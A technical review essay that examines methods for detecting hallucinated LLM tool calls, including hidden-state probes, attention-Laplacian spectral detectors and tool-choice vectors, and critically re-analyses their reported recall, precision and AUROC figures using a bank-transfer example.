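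1. The software removes the reference call from the prompt but keeps the request and its context.
2. The model writes its own call, and the software stores the final-layer hidden states from that run.
3. The software puts both calls into a standard form and compares the function names and arguments. If anything differs, it labels the model's call as hallucinated.

If the model writes `percent=0.15`, for example, the call gets the label "hallucinated".

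The errors are therefore ones the model makes naturally. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin et al., 2026) wrongly describes the labels as coming from deliberately corrupted reference calls. The difference matters because a probe trained on corrupted calls might learn to recognise the corruption instead of the model's own mistakes.

Healy and colleagues call their training "unsupervised", an idea they adapted from MIND. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024) introduced MIND, a detector for ordinary text that gets its labels by hiding names and other entities in Wikipedia articles. Their method doesn't require anyone to judge each call, but it still needs a reference call for every request, so a bank would have to collect correct calls for its own tools before it could train the probe.

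The comparison can also mislabel calls. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent calls are difficult to recognise by matching text, so some of the calls labelled "hallucinated" may be harmless variations. A probe cannot learn to predict these labelling errors reliably, which limits its accuracy.

### Three positions in one vector

A call has many tokens, and each has its own hidden state in the final layer. Healy and colleagues reduce them to one vector of fixed length:

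z = [ h(function name), mean of h(arguments), h(closing token) ]

For `transfer_funds(account="20418837", amount=250)`, the first part is the hidden state at the first token of `transfer_funds`. The second is the average hidden state across the argument tokens, and the third is the hidden state at the closing bracket. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the three parts together have 12,288.

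A hidden state can reflect only the text up to its position. The state at the function name comes after the request but before any arguments, while the state at the closing bracket comes after the entire call. Averaging the states over the arguments has the same drawback as averaging token probabilities, because one doubtful digit in the account number has little effect on the average. Healy and colleagues suggest summarising each argument separately in future work.

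The classifier is a neural network with two layers:

p = σ( w₂ · max(0, W₁z + b₁) + b₂ )

The first layer computes 512 weighted sums of the numbers in z and replaces any negative results with zero. The second layer combines those 512 results into one number, which the function σ converts into a probability that the call is hallucinated. Training sets the weights W₁ and w₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The researchers train a separate classifier for each language model because the hidden states of different models are not interchangeable.

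If p is above a threshold, the software around the model can block the call, ask the user, switch to a fallback or send the call back for repair. Healy and colleagues chose the threshold by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on a validation set, looking for balanced performance. They also rescaled the probabilities to improve calibration, but they do not report a calibration error. A developer would need to measure that error before using p in a rule based on how much harm a wrong call would do.

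The classifier adds very little computation. With 12,288 inputs, it has about 6 million weights and runs once per tool call, while Llama-3.1-8B uses about 8 billion weights for every token it generates.

The published settings don't quite match this design. The classifier has 4,096 inputs for Llama, 3,584 for Qwen-7B and 2,880 for GPT-OSS-20B, which is the length of one hidden state in each model, not three. The researchers may have compressed the vector first, which their design allows, or used a plain average over the tokens, which they recommend at the end of the paper. The main results may therefore not come from the full three-part vector.

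### Requests for five calculators

The researchers built five assistants from the Glaive data. The assistants cover arithmetic and unit conversion, personal finance, health measures such as body mass index, carbon footprints and energy use, and shop prices and discounts. The paper reports 2,411 calls in total for each model.

These tasks are narrower than a bank's. The tools mostly calculate a number, and each assistant received only requests that matched its own tools. The experiment gives little evidence about calls that look up a payee, depend on the result of an earlier call, or make changes that are hard to reverse.

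The results also combine all errors into one class, so they do not show which kinds the probe catches. They therefore do not support the abstract's claim that the method is particularly good at detecting argument errors and unsuitable tools.

How much the probe adds to simpler checks could depend heavily on the mix of errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 35,781 requests from the same dataset. The model got 28% of the calls wrong, and about two-thirds of those errors were arguments of the wrong data type, which a schema check catches without a probe. If Healy and colleagues' Llama calls had a similar mix, part of the probe's recall would come from errors that a schema check also catches.

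### The average and the wrong calls

Healy and colleagues' main comparison gives the probe on GPT-OSS-20B a precision, recall and accuracy of 0.86. Its caption says that the figures are for hallucinated calls. But their more detailed results put recall on hallucinated calls at 0.53, and 0.86 is an average over hallucinated and correct calls, weighted by the number of each:

(1,824 × 0.97 + 587 × 0.53) / 2,411 = 0.86

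Here 0.97 is the share of correct calls that the probe lets through. This average always equals the accuracy, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *recall_score* function.

The results for each model, with hallucinated calls as the class to detect, are:

| Model | Wrong calls | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy if every call runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
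| GPT-OSS-20B | 587 of 2,411 (24%) | 53% | 86% | 3% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,036 of 2,411 (43%) | 61% | 71% | 18% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 333 of 2,000 (17%) | 62% | 34% | 24% | 74% | 83% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe rarely interrupts a correct call, but it misses nearly half of the wrong ones. On Llama, it catches slightly more but raises many more false alarms. On Qwen-7B, about two in three flags are false alarms, and the probe is less accurate than executing every call. It makes about 527 mistakes, 400 of them false alarms, while executing every call would result in 333.

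The averages also distort the comparison with repeated sampling. Healy and colleagues claim that the probe has higher recall than their sampling baselines on all three models, but they compare the probe's averages with the baselines' recall on hallucinated calls alone. If both figures are for hallucinated calls, sampling has higher recall on GPT-OSS-20B (0.79 against 0.53) and Llama (0.73 against 0.61), and the probe does better only on Qwen-7B (0.62 against about 0.45). Even this comparison is uncertain, because the two sets of figures may come from different calls.

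A later paper, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), uses the lower figures, citing the probe's recall as 53% to 62%. It gives the probe's precision as 71% to 86%, which leaves out the 34% on Qwen-7B.

### When the probe is worth using

The Qwen-7B probe could still be useful even though it is less accurate than doing nothing, because accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. The cost rule from the previous section, in which L is the cost of a wrong call that runs, is a fairer test. The table below applies it to 1,000 calls, using the rounded rates that Healy and colleagues report.

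| Model | Wrong calls stopped | Correct calls withheld | Wrong calls that run | Share of executed calls that are wrong | Values of L for which the probe helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 129 | 23 | 114 | 13% | 0.2 to 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 262 | 103 | 168 | 26% | 0.4 to 3 |
| Qwen-7B | 103 | 200 | 63 | 9% | 2 to 10 |

The lower limit is the point at which the benefit of stopping wrong calls begins to outweigh the loss from withholding correct ones. On Qwen-7B, the probe stops 103 wrong calls but also withholds 200 correct ones, so using it is better than executing every call only if a wrong call does at least about twice as much harm as a correct call does good.

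Above the upper limit, the calls that the probe lets through do more harm than good. On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe lets through 734 correct calls and 114 wrong ones. At L = 9, the high-risk setting in the MICE experiments, their total value is 734 − 9 × 114 = −292, so a bank would do better to withhold every call. A stricter threshold might fix this, but Healy and colleagues report only one threshold per model.

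### How many calls were in the test

The paper describes splitting the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. But the detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama each cover 2,411 calls, the same number the researchers say they extracted for each model, when a 20% test set would have about 482. The results for Qwen-7B cover 2,000.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the results include the training calls, they are probably too favourable, since a classifier with millions of weights can partly memorise about 1,450 examples. The researchers might instead have rotated the test set, so that each call was tested once by a classifier that had not trained on it. That would be sound, but they don't describe doing it. A separate experiment on Qwen-7B, with 30% of the data held out for testing, reached about the same accuracy, 74%. This suggests that any inflation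 on Qwen-7B was small, although the experiment covered only the shopping assistant.

Similar requests in the training and test sets could also inflate the results. Healy and colleagues do not mention preventing this overlap. Noël and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, did prevent it when they later tested an eight-layer version of the probe, and they describe this as matching the original protocol.

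### Ten ways of pooling

The separate experiment on Qwen-7B compared ten ways of turning the final layer's hidden states into one vector. A selection of the results shows how little the choice mattered:

| Method | Length, in hidden states | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.721 | 74.6% |
| Last token only | 1 | 0.720 | 74.4% |
| First token, last token and average | 3 | 0.719 | 74.3% |
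| Average, maximum, and first, middle and last tokens | 5 | 0.718 | 74.2% |
| Minimum over all tokens | 1 | 0.716 | 73.9% |

All ten AUROCs are between 0.716 and 0.721. Healy and colleagues conclude that methods using the whole sequence consistently outperform those using a single token, but the last token alone had the second-highest AUROC. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a test set of a few hundred calls, so it is safer to conclude that a developer can use the simplest method.

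The three-part vector from the method section was not among the ten. The closest match combined the first token, the last token and the average, and it did no better than the average alone.

Healy and colleagues attribute the similar scores to signs of a hallucination being spread throughout the text. Another possible explanation is that the probe mainly recognises requests or tools that the model often gets wrong, which it could do from almost any token. The paper does not include a comparison with a classifier given only the tool's name, which would help to separate these explanations. The difference matters for the bank because a probe that flags transfers as risky in general cannot distinguish a wrong transfer from a correct one.

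### Whether the final layer sets the limit

On a poster about the work, Healy and colleagues suggest that the performance ceiling is inherent in the model's representations. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they only compared ways of pooling one layer of one model. Later results with other models and layers are considerably better.

Ke and colleagues rebuilt the three-part probe for Qwen3-4B and tested whether it could detect wrong arguments in calls to suitable tools, keeping all calls for a given prompt in the same data split. The probe's AUROC was 0.869 on Glaive and 0.863 and 0.846 on two other datasets. Their own detector, which reads 330 individual neurons from across the model, scored higher on Glaive, at 0.905, but lower on the other two, at 0.817 and 0.823. A probe on the final layer can therefore do much better than the 0.72 on Qwen-7B. The reason for the gap is unclear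 because the two studies differ in model, data and the kinds of error they include.

Other layers may work even better. Yeats and colleagues trained simpler probes, each based on a single weighted sum, on the last token of the call at every fifth layer. On the Berkeley benchmark, detection was best in the middle to late layers, and they suggest that the final layer may not be optimal. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions on Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 and then declined. It attributes the decline to the last layers preparing the next token and discarding information about confidence that isn't needed for that.

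On Glaive, Yeats and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 across five models with about 8 billion parameters each. These probes had far more training data than Healy and colleagues' probe, but Yeats and colleagues split the calls at random, so the training and test sets may have contained very similar requests.

The probes scored lower on a dataset they weren't trained on. When Yeats and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong values on Glaive and tested them on the Berkeley benchmark, or the reverse, the AUROC was at most about 0.70 to 0.75. Much of what a probe learns therefore seems specific to one set of tools and requests, so a bank can't assume that a probe trained on calculator calls will work on transfers.

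### What a single pass saves

Healy and colleagues' main argument for the probe is that it takes little computation compared with sampling. The probe can rate a call as soon as the model writes the closing bracket, so it barely delays a transfer even if the bank waits for the rating.

The final layer can also be easier to access. Yeats and colleagues used vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, which at the time exposed only the last layer's hidden states. To read the other layers, they had to process each prompt and finished call again with slower software. A developer might therefore accept a somewhat weaker signal from the final layer to avoid a second pass.

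Unlike sampling, the probe requires setup before use. With the stated split, each model needs about 1,450 calls with reference answers for training and another 480 for choosing the threshold. Changing the model means collecting new hidden states and retraining the probe. Healy and colleagues leave tests on new tools to future work.

They also do not compare the probe with token probabilities, which need neither extra samples nor training. Yeats and colleagues made that comparison on the Berkeley benchmark. Perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as the average negative log-likelihood, had a mean AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models with 70 billion. Most of the probes scored above 0.80, and probes on the larger models scored about 0.06 higher than probes on the smaller ones.

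Even these better probes raise many false alarms when set to catch most errors. At 90% recall, they flagged 50% to 60% of correct calls on the smaller models and about 34% on the larger ones.

In tasks with several steps, the probe's advantage over token probabilities may disappear. Bhandari and Lingthep trained a different final-layer probe on the AgentDojo tasks, using the hidden state just before the model began its call. Without an attack, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.70 on three models. The average entropy of the call's tokens, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over tokens, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and this probe could not use the call's arguments because the model had not yet written them. Still, for agents that work in several steps, token probabilities are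 worth trying before collecting labels for a probe.

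## Attention patterns compared with hidden states in seven models

A model's attention weights show which earlier tokens it drew on as it wrote each new one. If the account number in a transfer came from the conversation, some part of the model should have drawn on the tokens where the number appeared. In a paper for a 2026 workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, Noël and colleagues compared detectors that use attention with a probe on hidden states in seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that the best detector depends on model size, but their results are too uncertain to support this.

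### Attention as a graph

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The weights determine how much information each of those tokens contributes to the next hidden state. These weights can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each token and thicker lines between tokens for larger weights.

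Noël and colleagues average the attention weights over all the heads in a layer. In the resulting matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. They then remove direction by computing W = (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the row sums of W.

Take three tokens from the bank's app: "Maria" in the request, the function name, and the account number, treated as one token. Suppose the function name gives "Maria" a weight of 0.6, and the account number gives each of the other two a weight of 0.4. Any remaining weight stays with the token itself. Halving the weights between tokens gives links of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the Laplacian is:

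```
         Maria   function   account
L  =  [   0.5     −0.3      −0.2  ]
      [  −0.3      0.5      −0.2  ]
      [  −0.2     −0.2       0.4  ]
```

Each diagonal entry is the sum of one token's links to the others. Each remaining entry is a link with a minus sign.

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which Lx = λx for some non-zero vector x. This matrix has the eigenvalues 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The smallest is always 0 because every row sums to zero. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. It is 0 if the graph falls into separate pieces, and small if only weak links hold the pieces together. Here its eigenvector is (1, 1, −2), which separates the account number from the other two tokens. Multiplying the first row of L by this vector gives 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is 0.6 times the vector's first entry.

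Now suppose the account number gives almost all its attention to itself:

| | Connected | Nearly isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Function name's attention to "Maria" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Account number's attention to "Maria" | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Account number's attention to function name | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Account number's attention to itself | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Fiedler value | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Noël and colleagues expect hallucinated calls to look more like the last column, with attention split into loosely connected groups.

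A graph can be well connected even when the model used the wrong tokens. If the conversation contains two account numbers and the model draws on the wrong one, the Fiedler value may be just as high, because eigenvalues do not depend on which token is which. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves a related limit, that measures of this kind cannot distinguish a pattern of attention from the same pattern in reverse.

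### A single threshold on one layer

Noël had tried a simpler version in February 2026, using thresholds on individual measurements instead of a trained classifier. Noël describes one of these measurements, taken from layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, as a near-perfect detector because it caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls.

It flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls in the test, including roughly 690 of the 783 correct ones, so its precision was only 23.6%. Flagging every call would have given 100% recall and 21.7% precision, so the threshold helped very little. Its AUROC was 0.541.

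Combining several layers worked much better. On Mistral 7B, five measurements had a combined AUROC of 0.900 and caught 82.1% of the wrong calls with a precision of 60.5%, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 14%. On Llama's finance requests, a combination of three caught 86.1% with 81.0% precision. Precision was that high largely because 61.3% of the calls were wrong, and the detector still flagged about a third of the correct ones.

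Noël calls the method training-free, but a developer needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the thresholds. These thresholds do not carry over to another model or to very different tools.

### Three trained detectors

The workshop paper replaces hand-set thresholds with classifiers. From each layer's graph, Noël and colleagues compute five numbers, including the Fiedler value, the sum of the eigenvalues and a measure of how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. They use these numbers in two detectors and compare both with a hidden-state probe:

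| Detector | Name in the paper | Input | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | LMM | All five numbers from every layer | 200 small decision trees, each correcting the earlier ones |
| Trajectory | SpRich | Statistics on how each number changes across the layers, such as its mean and slope | Logistic regression |
| Hidden-state | Hidden | Amazon's three-position vector, taken from eight layers instead of one | Small neural network |

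For a 32-layer model, the per-layer detector has 160 inputs. The hidden-state probe has close to 100,000.

The trajectory detector can detect a gradual loss of connectedness, but its summary does not record which layer had an unusual value. The per-layer detector keeps that information and can learn a rule such as "flag the call if the Fiedler value at layer 12 is below 0.1".

Computing the eigenvalues exactly took 3.3 seconds per call. An approximation that keeps only each token's strongest links reduced this to 19 milliseconds. The developer also needs the attention weights, which closed models do not provide. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head's attention matrix has a million entries, about half of them zero.

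The researchers used 750 to 1,000 requests per model from Glaive, the dataset also used for Amazon's probe, and labelled each call by comparing it with the reference. They used 70% of the examples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so each test set contained about 110 to 150 calls.

The researchers labelled any output that could not be parsed as a call "hallucinated", which could make all the scores look better than they should. Ordinary software would reject such output without a probe. The paper does not report how many of the errors were of this kind.

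The split may also let similar requests into both the training and test sets. The researchers group examples by a hash, a short code computed from the reference call, and say that this keeps each prompt template in one set. But changing a single digit in the call changes the hash, so requests for a 15% discount on £80 and on £90 could end up in different sets even if the rest of the wording is identical.

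### Results on seven models

The table gives the AUROC of each detector, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Hidden-state | Per-layer | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.922 (0.87–0.96) | 0.918 (0.86–0.97) | 0.856 (0.78–0.92) |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 (0.94–0.99) | 0.918 (0.86–0.97) | 0.894 (0.83–0.95) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.947 (0.91–0.98) | 0.957 (0.92–0.99) | 0.896 (0.83–0.94) |
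| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.948 (0.91–0.98) | 0.933 (0.89–0.97) | 0.905 (0.85–0.96) |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.969 (0.93–1.00) | 0.924 (0.87–0.97) | 0.432 (0.33–0.54) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 (0.78–0.91) | 0.870 (0.81–0.92) | 0.888 (0.83–0.94) |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 (0.82–0.93) | 0.917 (0.87–0.96) | 0.907 (0.85–0.95) |

For Qwen, the per-layer detector used logistic regression because the decision trees fitted the training data too closely.

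All but one of the scores are between 0.848 and 0.969. The hidden-state probe averaged 0.926 over the seven models, and the per-layer detector averaged 0.920. Attention can therefore be about as informative as hidden states, even with far fewer inputs.

Log-probabilities did much worse. The abstract reports a range of 0.51 to 0.62 across seven models for log-probabilities and sampling consensus together, but the paper gives results for only five. Log-probabilities had AUROCs of 0.510, 0.579 and 0.615 on three of those. The researchers scored the other two by teacher forcing and got 0.672 for Gemma and 0.655 for Phi-4 14B. The Phi-4 figure treats a high probability as a warning. Treating a low probability as the warning, as is usual, would give about 0.35.

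Noël's earlier experiments had the same problem. The AUROC of perplexity was 0.79 on Mistral 7B but about 0.27 on a small Qwen model, which tended to give its wrong calls higher probabilities than its correct ones. Ye and colleagues reached 0.76 with token probabilities on the Berkeley tasks, so token probabilities can work better than they did on the Qwen model.

Length might explain some of the attention detectors' success. The sum of a Laplacian's eigenvalues equals the number of tokens minus the total attention that tokens give to themselves. In the three-token example, 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 3 − (1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1.4. A classifier given this sum can partly infer how long the text is. Length would be particularly useful for recognising the unparseable outputs if many of them are long answers in prose.

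In experiments on ordinary text, Dahlem and colleagues found that length alone predicted hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.74 and 0.56 on three benchmarks. Controlling for length lowered some detectors' scores by up to 0.28, but attention measures still had some predictive value. Noël and colleagues do not report a test using length alone.

They compare their detectors with an older attention method from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), which uses the largest Laplacian eigenvalues from every head to detect wrong answers to factual questions. On tool calls, that method scored between 0.623 and 0.899 on four models, below the per-layer detector on all four. It does not make the attention matrix symmetric first. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its eigenvalues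 are therefore just the diagonal entries of the matrix, which largely reflect how much attention each token receives.

### The failure on Phi-4 Mini

The trajectory detector scored 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini. The interval includes 0.5, so the result is consistent with guessing. Noël and colleagues attribute this result to grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory by letting several heads share some of their data. They argue that heads in the same group produce nearly the same attention pattern, so the Laplacian contains no useful information.

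This explanation is doubtful. In grouped-query attention, heads share keys and values, the vectors that represent the tokens they read from. But *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) explains that the model still evaluates every query head separately, so the attention patterns can differ. The trajectory detector also scored 0.856 to 0.896 on the three Llama models, which use the same design according to the workshop paper and the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*. On Phi-4 Mini itself, the per-layer detector scored 0.924 using numbers from the same graphs.

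The paper wrongly lists 32 query heads for Phi-4 Mini; Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives 24. The trajectory statistics or the software that computed them may have failed on this model. Until someone finds the cause, a developer cannot predict from a model's design whether the trajectory detector will work.

### Does the best detector depend on size?

Noël and colleagues recommend the per-layer detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the trajectory detector at 8 billion. Their table contradicts the recommendation for the smallest models, since the hidden-state probe had the higher score on three of the four models with up to 3 billion parameters. It also had the higher score on Phi-4 Mini.

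The exception, Llama 3.2 3B, has a gap of 0.010 (0.957 against 0.947). If 30 of 150 test calls were wrong, moving one wrong call from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.033, more than three times the gap.

On every model except Phi-4 Mini, the intervals of all three detectors overlap. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, because the detectors rated the same calls and their errors may be correlated. A paired test would account for this, but the paper does not include one. The recommendations for larger models are based on only two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

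The researchers suggest the signs of hallucination are concentrated in a few layers of small models and more spread out at 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the 32 layers had some signal on their own, but single layers averaged an AUROC of only 0.59. The per-layer detector scored a perfect 1.000 on its training calls and 0.870 on the test calls, so it had partly memorised the training data and might improve with more examples. The two attention detectors use different classifiers, so the trajectory detector's small lead could come mostly from logistic regression rather than from how it summarises the layers.

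The team ran a second experiment on Llama models alone to separate the effects of model size from those of model design. It used eight layers from each model and about 437 calls per model, roughly 66 of them for testing.

| Model | Hidden-state | Per-layer | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

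The hidden-state probe now scores highest at every model size. At 8 billion parameters, the detectors rank in the reverse order of the main experiment. The probe's score on that model rose from 0.848 to 0.916, which the researchers attribute to random variation in the smaller sample. If chance can move one score by 0.068, it could easily produce the 0.040 gap between the best and worst detectors on that model in the main experiment.

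This comparison is unfair to the attention detectors, because they lost at least half of their layers while the hidden-state probe used eight layers throughout. Under these conditions, the attention detectors improved with model size. The per-layer detector's interval was 0.43 to 0.70 on the smallest model and 0.73 to 0.93 on the largest. But in the main experiment, its score fell from 0.957 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.870 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

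These models also differ in how they were made, not only in size. Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning and then trained them on the outputs of larger Llama models. Dahlem and colleagues found no steady trend with size in their tests on ordinary text. Within one family of models, attention measures peaked at 160 million parameters.

Errors may not change steadily with model size. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta found that the share of calls to non-existent tools in the Qwen3 family was 0% at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.87% at 14 billion and 0% again at 32 billion. Five Claude models made no such calls in 2,599 attempts. If the mix of errors varies this irregularly with size, the best detector may too.

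There is much stronger evidence that either kind of trained probe beats log-probabilities on these requests. On the five models with both results, the gaps range from about 0.23 to 0.41 and are unlikely to be due to chance. For a small model with limited training data, the hidden-state probe looks safer because it stayed above 0.88 when the attention detectors fell nearly to the level of guessing. Otherwise, a developer should compare both on labelled calls from the relevant tools.

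### Combining the two signals

If attention and hidden states revealed different errors, a combined detector should do better than either alone. Noël and colleagues took a weighted average of the two scores and chose the weight on the validation set. The combined detector scored between 0.020 below and 0.004 above the best single detector. On the five smallest models, the weight on attention was at most 0.10, so the combined detector was nearly the same as the hidden-state probe.

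A classifier trained on both sets of inputs did not help either. This was a weak test because the researchers trained it on the validation set, which had about 150 examples for some 100,000 inputs.

The paper concludes that the two signals identify mostly the same errors. Yet the per-layer detector caught 14% to 31% of the wrong test calls that the hidden-state probe missed, while the probe caught at most 7% of those the detector missed. Some of these extra catches may reflect a looser threshold. The paper does not give the false alarm rates at which it counted them, so combining the two signals could still be useful.

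### Requests that need several calls

The final experiment used 500 harder requests from the Berkeley benchmark's Parallel, Multiple and Parallel-Multiple sets. The paper describes every request as needing two to four calls at once, although requests in the Multiple set need only one.

| Model | Hidden-state | Per-layer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.898 |
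| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.800 | 0.742 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

The attention detector has its largest lead in the study on the 8-billion-parameter model, but the intervals overlap (0.54–0.83 and 0.72–0.94), and their width suggests that the test included few wrong calls. On Qwen, combining the signals raised the score by 0.038, contrary to the paper's claim that combining them never helps, though this gain is also well within the margin of error. The paper gives no result for the trajectory detector, so no second benchmark supports the paper's recommendation for 8-billion-parameter models.

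Noël and colleagues say they trained the detectors only on single calls and applied them here unchanged. If so, the bank could check several transfers proposed in one step without collecting new training data. The researchers did not test sequences in which one call depends on the result of another, such as a transfer that follows a payee lookup.

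## Reading the choice of tool before the call is written

Amazon's probe and the attention detectors rate a call that the model has already written, but some evidence is available before then. Once the model has processed the tool definitions and the customer's message, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt reflects which tool it is likely to name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this hidden state to flag likely errors, and also altered it to test whether the model would then call a different tool.

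The study, presented at ICML 2026, covers 12 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A revision from December 2026 adds stricter tests, and some of them weaken the original results.

### One vector for each tool

To build a vector for `transfer_funds`, a developer would:

1. Collect two or three requests that should lead to that tool, such as "Pay Maria £250".
2. Run the model on each request, with the full list of tools in the prompt, and record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in one late layer.
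3. Average the recorded states.

For a new request, the software compares the hidden state at the same position with every tool's vector. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The warning signal is the gap between the two highest similarities. With invented numbers, two requests to the bank might look like this:

| Request | `transfer_funds` | `request_funds` | `find_payee` | Gap |
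|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Maria the £250 I owe her" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| "Sort out the £250 with Maria" | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The second request has the smaller gap, so the call that follows is more suspect. The similarities are all high partly because the prompts share the same tool definitions. Among 200 real tools, the average similarity between the vectors of two different tools was 0.96 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.79 on Qwen 3 4B.

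The comparison adds less than a tenth of a millisecond to prompt processing. It needs no labelled errors, but the developer must have access to hidden states and a few example requests for every tool.

### Error rates on the larger Gemma models

Wu and colleagues first tested the gap on 500 single-turn requests per model from the Berkeley benchmark, leaving each request out of the averages used to judge it. They then compared the quarter of requests with the smallest gaps to the quarter with the largest.

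| Model | Wrong calls, smallest gaps | Wrong calls, largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17% | 1% |

The abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* on the ICML website describes this as 14 to 21 times more wrong calls. The larger ratio probably depends on a single error. A quarter of the 500 requests is 125, and 21 wrong calls out of 125 compared with one out of 125 would give the reported rates of 17% and 1% and the ratio of 21. One more error among the requests with the largest gaps would have halved the ratio. The 14 cannot be a ratio of the rates in the table, because the second of those rates is zero.

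On the 12B model, flagging the half of requests with below-median gaps caught 92% of the errors. The model named the right tool about 95% of the time, so roughly 25 of the 500 calls were wrong. Flagging would then catch 23 of them and raise about 227 false alarms, for a precision of 9%.

The December revision describes a more serious problem. Some tools in the benchmark had no spare example requests, so Wu and colleagues built those tools' vectors from their descriptions instead. When only one tool on a list had example requests, the median gap was about four times as wide as on other lists, and the model almost never chose the wrong tool. Gemma 3 12B made no errors on 240 such calls.

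A wide gap could therefore mean only that the list was easy. To test this, the researchers used a flag that recorded only whether two or more tools on the list had example requests, with no information from inside the model. They then measured the gap again on just the lists with two or more such tools. The last column shows a separate text-only method, which compares the request with each tool's description using a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into vectors.

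| Model | Gap, all lists | List flag, all lists | Gap, lists with two or more | Text only, lists with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

These figures are AUROCs, and all are imprecise because each model made only 10 to 19 errors. Most of the gap's apparent success came from how the researchers built the vectors. On the remaining lists, the text-only method ranked errors better than the gap did, without access to the model. This check did not include Gemma 3 27B, whose 21-fold ratio may also come from how the vectors were built.

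### Choosing among similar tools

MetaTool, the plugin benchmark on which T-Lens did poorly, is a better test. Each request comes with ten similar tools, every tool has example requests, and the models choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect of holding back the 298 of 995 calls with the smallest gaps.

They compared the gap with the first-token margin, which is the difference between the model's output scores for the first tokens of the two leading tool names. The margin takes as little computation as the gap.

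| Model | Wrong calls | Wrong calls held | Correct calls held | Recall, gap | Recall, first-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 284 | 158 | 140 | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 282 | 95 | 203 | 34% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 252 | 149 | 149 | 59% | 64% |

Holding calls at random would give a recall of 30%. Using the gap does clearly better than that on two models but barely better on Qwen, where the AUROC was 0.53. The first-token margin is the safer choice because it worked on all three models.

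Wu and colleagues got better results by measuring the gap with the opening of the answer written into the prompt and the hidden state taken from an earlier layer. Recall on Qwen rose to 61% and the AUROC to 0.83. But they chose this method after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

The first-token margin works only if the next token begins a tool name, as it did in the MetaTool prompts. On the Berkeley requests, Gemma 3 4B's output began with the tool name in 1 of 495 calls, and the margin was worse than the gap at ranking errors.

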